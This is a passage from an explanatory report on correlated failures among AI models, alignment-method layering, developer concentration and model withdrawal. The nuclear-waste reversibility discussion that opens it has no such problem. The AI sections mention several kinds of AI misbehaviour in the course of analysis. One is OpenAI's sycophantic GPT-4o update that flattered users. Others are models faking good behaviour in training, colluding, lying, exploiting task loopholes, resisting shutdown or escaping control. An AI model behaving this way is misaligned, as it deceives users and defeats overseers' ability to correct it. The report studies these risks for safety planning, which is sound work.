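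The cost of retrieval may fall on people who never used the electricity. French waste producers pay for Cigéo and have to set money aside in advance, but future retrieval is hard to budget for. If retrieval in 2100 cost €10 billion at today's prices, producers would need to set aside about €2.3 billion now at a return of 2 percent a year above inflation, or about €4.8 billion at 1 percent. The fund would also have to remain intact through 74 years of political change and financial crises.

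Leaving the waste at the surface would also be a burden. France's former nuclear safety institute argued that long-term storage needs constant maintenance and repeated repackaging, and that nobody can guarantee such care forever. In March 2026 a French expert committee found no realistic alternative to deep disposal and advised against delaying it while research continued. Keeping a repository reversible for a period gives later generations a choice, but it also leaves them some of the work that a closed repository would spare them.

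Money is a smaller obstacle than these sums suggest. Amblard and Salmon cite a 2012 estimate by France's national audit office that doubling Cigéo's cost would raise the yearly cost of producing nuclear electricity by about 1 percent. They recommend adding a safety margin to the official budget. Part of that margin could pay for retrieval, so that the people who benefit from the electricity would cover more of the risk.

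### Does the promise mainly serve acceptance?

Critics suspect that reversibility is mostly a way of making burial politically acceptable. During the debate on the 2016 law, the senator Ronan Dantec warned that the definition of reversibility could be hazy. The environment minister Nicolas Hulot later told a parliamentary inquiry into nuclear safety that the technology for reversibility did not yet seem fully established. Members of the inquiry were doubtful after visiting Andra's site. Global Chance (2024), an association critical of the project, recalls that the original condition was that people could easily recover buried waste.

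The suspicion has some basis, since the promise of reversibility began with public opposition and its legal definition now covers much more than retrieving waste. But a promise made to win support can still be binding. The law forbids the safety authority from approving full operation unless the repository guarantees reversibility, and it requires retrieval tests during a pilot phase. Stocamine had no comparable phase that could have shown its promise was failing before large quantities of waste arrived.

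The strength of the French duty will depend on what counts as a failed test. If Andra sets its own standards after seeing the results, almost any result could pass. ANCCLI wants the criteria fixed beforehand and kept the same across reviews, with an independent check of the retrieval tests. Parliament also needs a practical alternative to approval in 2060, such as enough surface storage for the waste if it votes to stop.

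### A checklist for legal duties of reversibility

The same checks apply to a legal duty of reversibility for any technology, though the details will differ:

| Question | What to look for |
|---|---|
| What must people be able to undo? | A duty that covers what is already in place, not only plans for expansion |
| When does the period begin and end? | A stated starting event, and enough time after the last irreversible step |
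| How difficult may reversal become? | Limits on time, cost and danger to workers, instead of words such as "easily" |
| Has anyone tried it? | Tests under realistic conditions, including damaged equipment, with results checked by outsiders |
| Would the records be good enough? | The location, contents and condition of every item, kept in more than one place |
| Where would the removed material go? | A store that exists, or a reserved site with a construction time |
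| Who would pay? | A protected fund, with estimates that someone updates regularly |
| Who can order a reversal? | A named body that decides before most of the money is spent, and a rule for what happens if it does nothing |
| What can people no longer change? | A public list, updated before each new commitment |
| When does safety come first? | Conditions for closing early, including after a loss of funding or staff |

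## Measuring whether AI models fail together

Many organizations now use one AI model to check another's work, or let several models vote on an answer. This is a hedge, like a second reactor design, and it helps only when the second model is right where the first is wrong. Researchers have tried to measure how often that happens, mostly with language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

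### Why models from different companies resemble one another

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) suggests several reasons why AI models might make the same errors. Companies train their models on large parts of the same public internet, so an error that many websites repeat can reach every model. They then adjust the models using people's ratings of the answers, and raters at different companies may reward similar habits. Most models also have the same basic architecture, the transformer.

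Another possible cause is *distillation*, training a model on another model's outputs. The new model learns to imitate the other model's answers, including the wrong ones, so a weakness can pass between companies that share neither data nor staff. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) suspect that distillation helps explain why models from 20 providers differ so little, but they did not test this.

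Outsiders often can't tell how two models are related. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong. They knew of no public link between the two models. An overlap this large suggests a common origin, but it doesn't show what that origin is.

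### How a better algorithm can leave everyone worse off

People usually worry about a monoculture, in which many users rely on the same technology, because one unexpected flaw could harm them all. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that a monoculture can do harm even when nothing unexpected happens.

Suppose two firms each want to hire one person, and one applicant is far better than the rest. Each firm's own reviewer ranks this applicant first 60 percent of the time and last otherwise, independently of the other firm's reviewer. A vendor sells an algorithm that ranks the applicant first 80 percent of the time and last otherwise, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order. Each firm's chance of getting the best applicant is then:

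| | Other firm uses its own reviewer | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own reviewer | 42% | 36% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 56% | 40% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, so both buy it. Each then has a 40 percent chance, although each would have had a 42 percent chance if both had used their own reviewers. When the algorithm misses the best applicant, there is no second reviewer to notice.

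In this example, the trap exists only if the algorithm's accuracy is between 75 and 84 percent. Below that range, a firm does better to keep its own reviewer when the other firm uses the algorithm. Above it, both firms do best by sharing the algorithm.

Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem requires two conditions. The firm that hires second must do better with an independent ranking than with an equally accurate copy of its competitor's. It must also do better when its competitor's ranking is less accurate. If both conditions hold, then for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will choose even though it leaves them worse off. Several standard models of ranking errors meet these conditions, but in one common model sharing a ranking makes no difference, and in another a firm can do better by sharing.

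The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples are small. In one, the total value of the people hired was about 4 percent lower, and in another, with three firms, each firm's result fell from 0.552 to 0.551. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in the kind of hiring market it models. These everyday losses are therefore a weaker argument for diversity than the danger of a hidden flaw, which Kleinberg and Raghavan deliberately left out.

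Raghavan has since argued that critics exaggerate the problem. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that a vendor could combine many algorithms into one shared system. In the example, a shared list could begin with the first reviewer's top choice, followed by the second reviewer's. If both firms used this list, one of them would hire the best applicant 84 percent of the time, the same as with separate reviewers. Hedden and Raghavan are unsure whether this is feasible. The shared system would also make every firm depend on the software that combines the rankings.

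### How often two wrong models give the same answer

Kim and colleagues tested over 350 models on two public leaderboards and a set of résumés. Two accurate models often agree simply because both are right, so the researchers looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often they gave the same wrong answer.

| | HELM (Stanford University) | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
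| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same wrong answer, on average | 60% | 42% |
| Expected if models chose among wrong answers at random | 33% | 13% |
| Pairs above the random rate | 97.5% | 100% |

On the Hugging Face leaderboard, two models from the same company gave the same wrong answer about 7 percentage points more often than otherwise similar pairs. Sharing an architecture added about 8 points. On HELM, where the architecture was often secret, sharing a company added only 2 points. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, they gave the same wrong answer about 13.5 points more often on HELM and 5 points more often on Hugging Face. Someone who buys the two most accurate models may therefore get two that are especially likely to make the same mistakes.

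In the résumé test, 20 models rated 60 résumés for 30 jobs. If 20 firms each interviewed a random quarter of applicants, about 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview. When each firm instead used a randomly chosen model, about 20 percent got no interview. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable. Hedden and Raghavan add that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people will go without a job however firms rank them. Kim and colleagues also simulated firms that each had one job to fill. Among the firms that used AI, those sharing a single model made the worst hires. Those using each AI company's newest model made the best, even though the newest models were more alike than a random selection, so accuracy mattered more than diversity in that test.

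Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that corrects for chance agreement:

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

On yes-or-no questions, two models that are each right 90 percent of the time and make errors independently would agree on 82 percent of answers. If they actually agree on 91 percent, the extra 9 points are half of the possible 18, so their similarity is 0.5. For questions with more options, the measure counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gives to each answer.

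Goel and colleagues compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers and found that similarity rose with accuracy. The trend was stronger among models further trained to follow instructions, which fits the idea that this training makes models more alike. Their preliminary analysis also suggests that changing the architecture might not be enough to make models differ.

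They then used nine models as judges of 39 models' written answers. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family rated a smaller Qwen model 71 percent correct and a Llama model 67 percent correct, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version, by 51 to 41 percent. Choosing a judge from another company does not remove this bias if the two models make similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that part of the reason is that a judge counts a wrong answer as correct when it makes the same mistake itself.

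### The dispute over what independence would look like

These results depend on what the researchers expected from unrelated models. Kim and colleagues assumed that a model was equally likely to pick any of the wrong answers, and Goel and colleagues assumed that a model was equally likely to be right on every question. But some questions are harder than others, and that alone makes unrelated models fail together more often than such baselines predict, as Eckhardt and Lee showed with their model of separately written programs.

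In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalyzed data from the same two leaderboards with a baseline in which a model's chance of being right depends on its ability and the question's difficulty. They estimated both from the models' answers. With this baseline, the unexplained correlation between models shrank sharply, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

That does not necessarily mean there was little monoculture. Jo and colleagues point out that if all the models share a blind spot, the questions in it will look hard, and the baseline will treat the shared failure as expected. When they analyzed only OpenAI's models, they found almost no unexplained correlation between them. As they added models from other companies, correlation appeared among the same OpenAI models. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain any pattern of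 agreement.

Jo and colleagues could not decide which explanation was right for HELM. On Hugging Face, the models fell into two clusters that matched their developers more closely than the subjects they were good at. The researchers take this as evidence of some monoculture.

For someone who needs a backup, how often two models fail together matters more than why, but the cause matters when choosing a remedy. A model from another company may help if the first two models share a weakness, but not if the questions are hard for every model.

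One way around the problem is to measure difficulty without using the models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences were logically related, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. If *k* judges have an average error correlation of *r*, they are worth this many independent votes:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

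Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only about 2.6. A majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single model.

Kohli measured difficulty by how much the 100 people disagreed. In the main test, difficulty explained 7 to 14 percent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved, and in the other tests it explained at most about a third. This is good evidence that difficulty only partly explains the gap, though a question that divides people is not always hard for models. On sentences that people read differently, some answers counted as wrong may also have been reasonable.

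Studies of other tasks give similar results. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that 30 rough numerical estimates from different small models were worth about 1.65 independent ones. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), all 67 models missed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, so no method of choosing among their answers could have solved them.

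### Forecasts by models and by people

Spiro asked three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, to answer 568 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website, about events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites for human forecasters. Removing questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training made little difference.

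The figure of 0.77 probably overstates how many mistaken beliefs the models share. Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. If two people answered "50 percent" to every question, their errors would have a correlation of 1 even if they shared no particular mistaken belief. All three models also overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a common bias.

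Spiro also tested whether people had adopted the models' errors, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The human forecasts moved toward the models' forecasts, but they also moved toward the true outcomes. After allowing for that, Spiro detected no influence from the models. The test had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an influence of the size it estimated, so the result is only weak evidence that there was none. The website's forecasters were also more accurate than any of the three models, so they had less reason than most people to copy the models.

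The pattern of human errors across five topics closely resembled the models' pattern before the launch, but not afterward. That fits the idea that models inherited people's biases from their training data, though five topics are too few to establish it.

### Training several models from one dataset

In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) ask how a developer with a single dataset could train several accurate models that rarely all fail on the same person. This would be straightforward with a separate dataset for each model, because the models' errors would be independent.

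Whether models trained on the same dataset fail together depends on where their errors come from. Training usually involves random choices, such as the order in which the computer processes the examples. If an unlucky choice caused the error, training again with new random choices may avoid it. Cohen and colleagues prove that this works for "replicable" methods, which produce nearly the same model from different samples of data if the random choices stay the same. With these methods, the chance that every model fails shrinks exponentially with the number of training runs.

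Retraining does not help if the error comes from the data. Suppose one applicant in 1,000 belongs to a group with unusual but good qualifications. A dataset of 1,000 people has a 37 percent chance of including nobody from that group, and every model trained on it may then reject the group's members. The developer would need data on 3,000 people to reduce that chance to 5 percent, and on about 5,000 to reduce it below 1 percent. These are mathematical results about yes-or-no decisions, and Cohen and colleagues did not test the method on language models.

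### How to test a set of models

An organization can test models on questions from its own work. It needs a large set of questions, including hard and unusual ones, with answers that people have checked without using the models. It should ask each model every question several times, because a model's answers can vary; Tieman and Markou used five runs.

The next step is to sort the results for each pair of models. Here are invented results for two pairs on 1,000 questions:

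| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 790 | 845 |
| One right, one wrong | 120 | 130 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 30 | 20 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 60 | 5 |

Both pairs agree on 850 questions, so the overall rate of agreement cannot distinguish them. But when the models in pair 1 agree, they are wrong about 7 percent of the time, compared with 0.6 percent for pair 2. If people step in only when two models disagree, they will miss these errors.

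If the second model is a backup that must give the right answer by itself, questions that both models get wrong in different ways also count as failures. Assuming the models in each pair are equally accurate, when one model in pair 1 is wrong, the other is also wrong 60 percent of the time. In pair 2, the figure is 28 percent.

Jo and colleagues recommend comparing these counts with several baselines. If the models in pair 1 failed independently, both would be wrong on about 23 questions instead of 90. The tester should repeat the calculation separately for easy and hard questions, as rated by people. If the models still fail together more often than expected within each group, that suggests a shared weakness. Jo and colleagues also advise including a varied set of models, because it is hard to see what similar models have in common without different ones to compare them with.

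Before replacing a model to get more diversity, the tester should check how accurate the replacement is. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of *r*, the rate is:

p₁p₂ + *r* × √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

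If two models each accept 20 percent of false claims and the correlation between their errors is 0.36, both will accept the same false claim 9.8 percent of the time. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this to 8.2 percent, while halving both error rates and leaving the correlation at 0.36 lowers it to 4.2 percent.

Gorbett and colleagues found a similar pattern in 15 models, using simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activity. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another type of classifier, that share was slightly higher for pairs from different families.

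Testers can find some errors that two models share without knowing the right answers. They ask both models about two opposite claims, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. On three datasets, Gorbett and colleagues found that 8 to 37 percent of what two models jointly accepted was false, and that this check could prove that at least 2 to 11 percent was false. The check misses shared errors when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are consistent.

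### What known errors reveal about unknown ones

If two models often fail together on such tests, that is a good reason not to rely on one to catch the other's mistakes. Finding that they rarely do is weaker evidence that one can be relied on, because the tests cover only questions that someone thought to ask. The tests also mark an error as correct when the models share it with the people who wrote the answers.

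Similarity on one task carries over to others to some extent. Tieman and Markou measured how differently 38 models structured their responses to 100 open-ended prompts, by checking how well a file-compression program could shorten two models' responses together. Pairs whose responses differed more in structure tended to give the same wrong answer less often on ten unrelated sets of questions. The correlation was modest, averaging −0.22, but it was negative on all ten. Once the researchers accounted for structure, differences in meaning did not predict fewer shared errors.

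Signs of a particular shared error carry over less well to new data. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to pick out false claims that two models both accepted. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.82 on familiar kinds of data and between 0.64 and 0.66 on datasets it had not seen.

In coding competitions, entrants can see their scores on a public test, but the organizers also score their programs on data the entrants have not seen. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) found that when the entries in a competition were more alike, their scores fell further on the unseen data. This is only a correlation, and the competitions may have differed in other ways. Still, it suggests that an organization could choose its models using one set of questions, then test them on subjects that played no part in the choice.

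## Deciding how much diversity and reversibility to build into AI

An organization can protect itself against one faulty model by also using another that rarely fails in the same cases. It can do little about a weakness that affects every large language model, or about a dangerous model that nobody can withdraw. Responsibility for those problems lies with developers, research funders and governments.

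### Where AI could be diverse

AI can be diverse at several levels, and each protects against a different kind of surprise:

| Level | Surprise it hedges against | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Research approach | A flaw common to all large language models | Compute and researchers for designs that may never compete; new inspection methods |
| Developer | One company's collapse, bad training decision or abuse of power | Repeated training runs; scarce talent divided; more companies to inspect |
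| Model | A fault in one model | Testing each model and adapting software to it |
| Safety method | A method that stops working as models change | Extra compute or weaker performance; specialists to check that the methods are compatible |
| Supplier to one organization | An outage, a price rise or the withdrawal of a model | A second integration, contract and security review |

Diversity at one level doesn't guarantee it at another. Ten developers may all train the same kind of model on much the same text, and two suppliers may sell access to the same developer's model. The tradeoffs also differ by level. If five developers divide a fixed stock of chips equally, each can use only a fifth of it for its largest training run. An organization that adds a second supplier doesn't pay for that training, so most of its extra cost is integration and inspection.

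### Many developers or few

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for having many AI developers. They oppose "nonproliferation" policies, which limit who can obtain powerful AI. If many products rely on one model, an attacker who finds a weakness in it can exploit them all. Limiting AI to a few companies also leaves society badly prepared if someone leaks a model or a safety technique fails, and it denies outside researchers the deep access that safety research needs. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead prioritize resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and recover from it.

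Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that merging the Western projects to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches people at most intellectual work, would make a coup easier. A single project would have no competitors with the expertise and motive to expose its misconduct. The paper tentatively concludes that a merger would probably do more harm than good.

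The opposing case concerns superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues that building it anywhere would threaten everyone. Developers cannot yet stop today's models from lying to users or exploiting loopholes in their tasks, and a mistake with a superintelligence might be impossible to correct. The paper proposes an agreement led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations and monitor those above 10²².

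Competition could also make each developer less careful. In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled teams that each gain by finishing first and can speed up by neglecting safety. In their model, adding teams can increase the danger, especially when winning depends more on taking risks than on skill. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) fear that competing countries will neglect safety in the same way, though they think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

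Suppose each of five developers has an independent 2 percent chance of causing an uncontained catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 9.6 percent. If competition doubles each developer's chance to 4 percent, the total rises to 18.5 percent. But a government may be able to merge only some of the projects. If four of the five are Western and merge into one, two remain. Forethought warns that China might respond by speeding up. The merger would bring the total below 9.6 percent only if each remaining project's chance stayed below about 4.9 percent.

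Independence has the opposite effect here to the one it has on contained failures. If all five developers used the same safety method and a flaw in it was the only danger, the chance of a catastrophe would be 2 percent, the same as with one developer. Using five unrelated methods would raise it to 9.6 percent. More variety also makes it more likely that someone will find a safe method, but that helps only if the others adopt it in time.

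The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether an uncontainable system is realistic. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that promoting competition and open releases might make a superintelligence harder to control, but they would still promote both, cautiously, and be ready to change course.

The two positions are partly compatible, because the number of models in use can differ from the number of attempts to build something more powerful. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using today's AI, so a hospital could still buy models from several companies. Deciding where to set the limit is harder. Scher and colleagues say that nobody knows how large a training run has to be before it becomes dangerous, so they chose a low threshold. Limiting the number of developers isn't enough by itself, since one company that makes five dangerous attempts takes the risk five times.

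### Whether safety methods fail together

Many AI companies rely on layers of protection, but how much these layers reduce risk depends on how often they fail together. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares a single method that fails 1 percent of the time with ten methods that each fail 10 percent of the time. The chance that all ten fail is one in 10 billion if they fail independently, but 10 percent if they always fail together.

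Even a partly shared cause of failure removes most of the benefit of adding methods. Suppose each method has a 10 percent chance of failing, half of which comes from one condition that defeats every method. If the methods otherwise fail independently, adding a second cuts the risk that they all fail from 10 to about 5.3 percent, but adding eight more only lowers it to about 5 percent.

Dung and Mai examined seven alignment methods, which are ways to design or train AI so that it does not cause harm. Three use feedback: people rate a model's answers, another AI rates them using written rules, or a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. In representation engineering, researchers find and adjust the internal activity linked to a concept such as honesty. Scientist AI, proposed by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, is a system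 designed to explain and predict without pursuing goals.

This is how Dung and Mai judge six of the methods under seven conditions:

| Condition | Three feedback methods | Debate | Representation engineering | Scientist AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers refuse extra cost or weaker performance | Holds | Unclear | Holds | May fail |
| Abilities advance very far or very suddenly | May fail | May fail | Holds | Unclear |
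| Models learn early to fake good behavior | May fail | Holds | May fail | Holds |
| AI systems collude | Two may fail | May fail | Holds | Unclear |
| Training on a narrow bad task causes wider misbehavior | May fail | May fail | Holds | Holds |
| Checking work is hardly easier than doing it | May fail | May fail | Holds | Holds |
| Good behavior in training does not carry over to new situations | May fail | May fail | May fail | Holds |

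The feedback methods, which best suit today's training process, share almost all their weaknesses, so combining them adds little protection. Debate and representation engineering share only one. Dung and Mai therefore recommend research on combining these two, though nobody has shown that debate works in a leading model.

The seventh method is iterated amplification, in which a person divides a hard task among weaker AI systems and trains a stronger one on the combined result. Dung and Mai mark the method as safe from deception and collusion in their summary table, but write in their discussion that it may be prone to both.

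These are two researchers' judgments, not measurements. A condition that might defeat a method will not always do so, and counting conditions gives likely and remote ones equal weight. The analysis also leaves out monitoring and other controls used after training, which may fail for different reasons and so could be good additional layers.

The general advice to look for dissimilar methods is sounder than the individual entries. Suppose a developer has a method that fails 10 percent of the time. One candidate second layer fails only 5 percent of the time overall, but 40 percent of the time when the existing method fails. Another fails 20 percent of the time, regardless of whether the existing method fails. Adding the more reliable candidate leaves a 4 percent chance that both layers fail, while adding the less reliable one leaves a 2 percent chance.

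Dung and Mai also suggest keeping some methods in reserve. If models began to resist shutdown, for example, developers could switch to a training method designed to prevent that. As with reserve algorithms in cryptography, someone would have to develop the method before anyone needed it.

### Funding designs unlike today's models

Dung and Mai expect Scientist AI to perform worse than competing products for the foreseeable future, which would give private companies little reason to pay for it. They therefore propose that publicly funded programs pursue it. Its developers would have to train the central parts from scratch, and it might pursue goals after all once it became capable enough.

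*The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026) gives a broader reason not to settle on one approach too early. For decades most researchers blamed stomach ulcers on excess acid, partly because an influential study seemed to rule out bacteria. A few kept working on the bacterial explanation, which proved correct. Singer and Garzino Demo argue that AI has a similar problem because companies gain publicity and investment when a single model tops a public ranking. As a remedy, they propose teams of AI agents that reason in different ways. Such teams could widen the search for ideas, but a team made up entirely of large language models would still be exposed to any flaw those models share.

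Funding different designs conflicts with the agreement Scher and colleagues propose. They expect that approaches other than deep learning, the basis of today's leading models, would probably need much less computing power. Inspectors who count chips could miss a dangerous project, so the agreement would also restrict research on any approach that seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. A public program could reduce this conflict by funding small versions first and requiring an outside safety review before each larger one.

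### What financial regulators have said

Financial regulators have focused on suppliers. In *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates regulators internationally, warned that generative AI depends on a few suppliers of specialized hardware, cloud computing and trained models. It proposed ways to track how critical each supplier is, how concentrated the market is and how easily firms could replace a supplier. According to A-Team Insight, the FSB thinks smaller suppliers and models with published weights may reduce this dependence.

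In 2026, two Canadian regulators used the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 as a case study in relying on a few suppliers. Wealth Professional's *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets* puts the losses at about $5.4 billion.

In August 2026, FSB chair Andrew Bailey wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors about the most advanced AI models, especially their effect on cyberattacks (FSB, 2026). He called for preparations for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies" and for the ability to rebuild critical systems on empty machines (ABA Banking Journal, 2026).

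Bailey's scenario shows a weakness in backup plans that firms make separately. If most banks choose the same second supplier, a failure at the first will send them all to the second at once, and it may not have enough capacity.

### Hosted models and published weights

Developers can release a model by hosting it on servers they control, where users send it requests over the internet, or by publishing its weights, the numbers set during training. A developer can replace or switch off a hosted model for everyone, but cannot recall published weights, because anyone with a copy can keep running and sharing it.

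A developer that hosts a model can publish the weights later, but it cannot take them back once they are public. Waiting therefore has a quasi-option value if the developer will learn more about the model's dangers in the meantime. This value may often be small. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that models with published weights are only months behind the best hosted ones. If a similar model will soon be public anyway, holding one back gains little time, though defenders can use those months to repair their systems. But promoting open releases fits poorly with their own advice to be ready to change course, since a government that changed its mind could stop only future releases.

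For users, a model with published weights can be a more reversible choice than a hosted one, because a company with its own copy can return to an old version at any time. A customer of a hosted model can do so only while the supplier keeps that version available.

### Withdrawing GPT-4o

OpenAI has withdrawn versions of its model GPT-4o in very different circumstances. One was a sycophantic update, released in April 2025, that flattered users, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update did well in standard tests, and a small group of trial users liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released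 it anyway.

OpenAI finished the release on a Friday and saw by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, a process that took about 24 hours. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of this failure, sycophancy, for some time, but none of the tests required before release measured it.

Retiring the whole model was much harder. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, users objected so strongly that it restored access. By January 29, 2026, only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. OpenAI announced a new retirement date that day and removed the model from ChatGPT on February 13, though some business customers could use it in custom versions of ChatGPT until April 3 (OpenAI, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, 2026).

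Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o. Many users had developed habits and expectations around the model that did not transfer to another, even one that could do the same tasks. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a separate study of 1,482 posts, found that about 27 percent expressed an emotional attachment to the model, and 6 percent expressed both attachment and practical dependence. People who post in a campaign are not typical users, so these figures do not show how common such attachment was among GPT-4o users.

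OpenAI began to remove the April update only a few days after its full release, so few people could have come to depend on it. GPT-4o itself had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. Wu notes that OpenAI considered lower emotional reliance one of GPT-5's improvements. Users' emotional reliance on GPT-4o therefore worried the company and also helped make the model hard to withdraw.

Stopping a model also does not undo what it has already done. Restoring the old version in April ended the flattery, but anyone who had quit a job or started a quarrel on the model's advice still had to live with the result. The remedies OpenAI listed all concerned future testing and communication. Developers might not even be able to stop a system that could escape human control. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) argues that they may therefore be unable to align such systems by trial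 and error.

### One supplier or two

Suppose an insurer uses a hosted model to process 100,000 claims a year, and each working day without it costs £50,000. It has three ways to prepare for losing its supplier, with these invented figures:

| Arrangement | Extra cost per year | Working days lost | Loss if the supplier fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| One supplier, no plan | £0 | 40 | £2 million |
| One supplier and a rehearsed exit plan | £40,000 | 15 | £750,000 |
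| A second supplier ready to take over | £180,000 | 2 | £100,000 |

The £180,000 covers connecting, testing and maintaining the second system, reviewing its security and contract, and losing the first supplier's bulk discount.

The exit plan is worth its cost if the yearly chance of losing the supplier is above 3.2 percent. The second supplier is worth its cost compared with having no plan if that chance is above about 9.5 percent. But it costs £140,000 more than the exit plan and saves only £650,000 more if the supplier is lost, so choosing it over the exit plan makes sense only above about 22 percent. If a quarter of the failures would disable both suppliers, that threshold rises to about 29 percent. This insurer should probably start with the exit plan, while a hospital that cannot wait 15 days may need the second supplier.

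The insurer's losses also depend on how much notice it gets. ChatGPT users got two weeks, or about ten working days, before GPT-4o's retirement. With that much notice, the insurer would lose about five days if it had an exit plan and 30 if it didn't. It should therefore negotiate a notice period at least as long as its switching time, and ask whether it can refuse updates. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* states that the company automatically moves Enterprise and Edu customers to its newest models and offers older ones only for a limited transition.

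Before signing a second contract, the insurer should check whether the two suppliers use the same cloud provider or resell the same model, and whether the second guarantees enough capacity in an emergency. It could also run a model with published weights on its own computers. No supplier could withdraw that model, but the insurer would need hardware and staff to run it.

Using the second model to catch mistakes is a separate expense, because it has to process every claim. Suppose the main model gets 4,000 claims a year wrong, and the second gives the same wrong answer on half of them. Comparing their answers would then reveal 2,000 errors. If running the second model and having staff settle the disagreements costs £200,000 a year, each error caught costs £100. The insurer can measure beforehand how often the models make the same mistakes by testing both on old claims.

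The exit plan should name the person who can order a switch and the events that would trigger one, such as a day-long outage or a jump in errors. The insurer should keep its instructions, test claims and records outside the supplier's system, and process a day's real claims on the replacement every few months. Staff also need a way to handle urgent claims by hand in case both suppliers fail.

Switching does not correct decisions that a faulty model has already made. At 400 claims each working day, a fault unnoticed for five days affects up to 2,000 customers. The insurer needs a record of which model version handled each claim, staff to review the affected claims, and a way to reopen any that the model wrongly refused.
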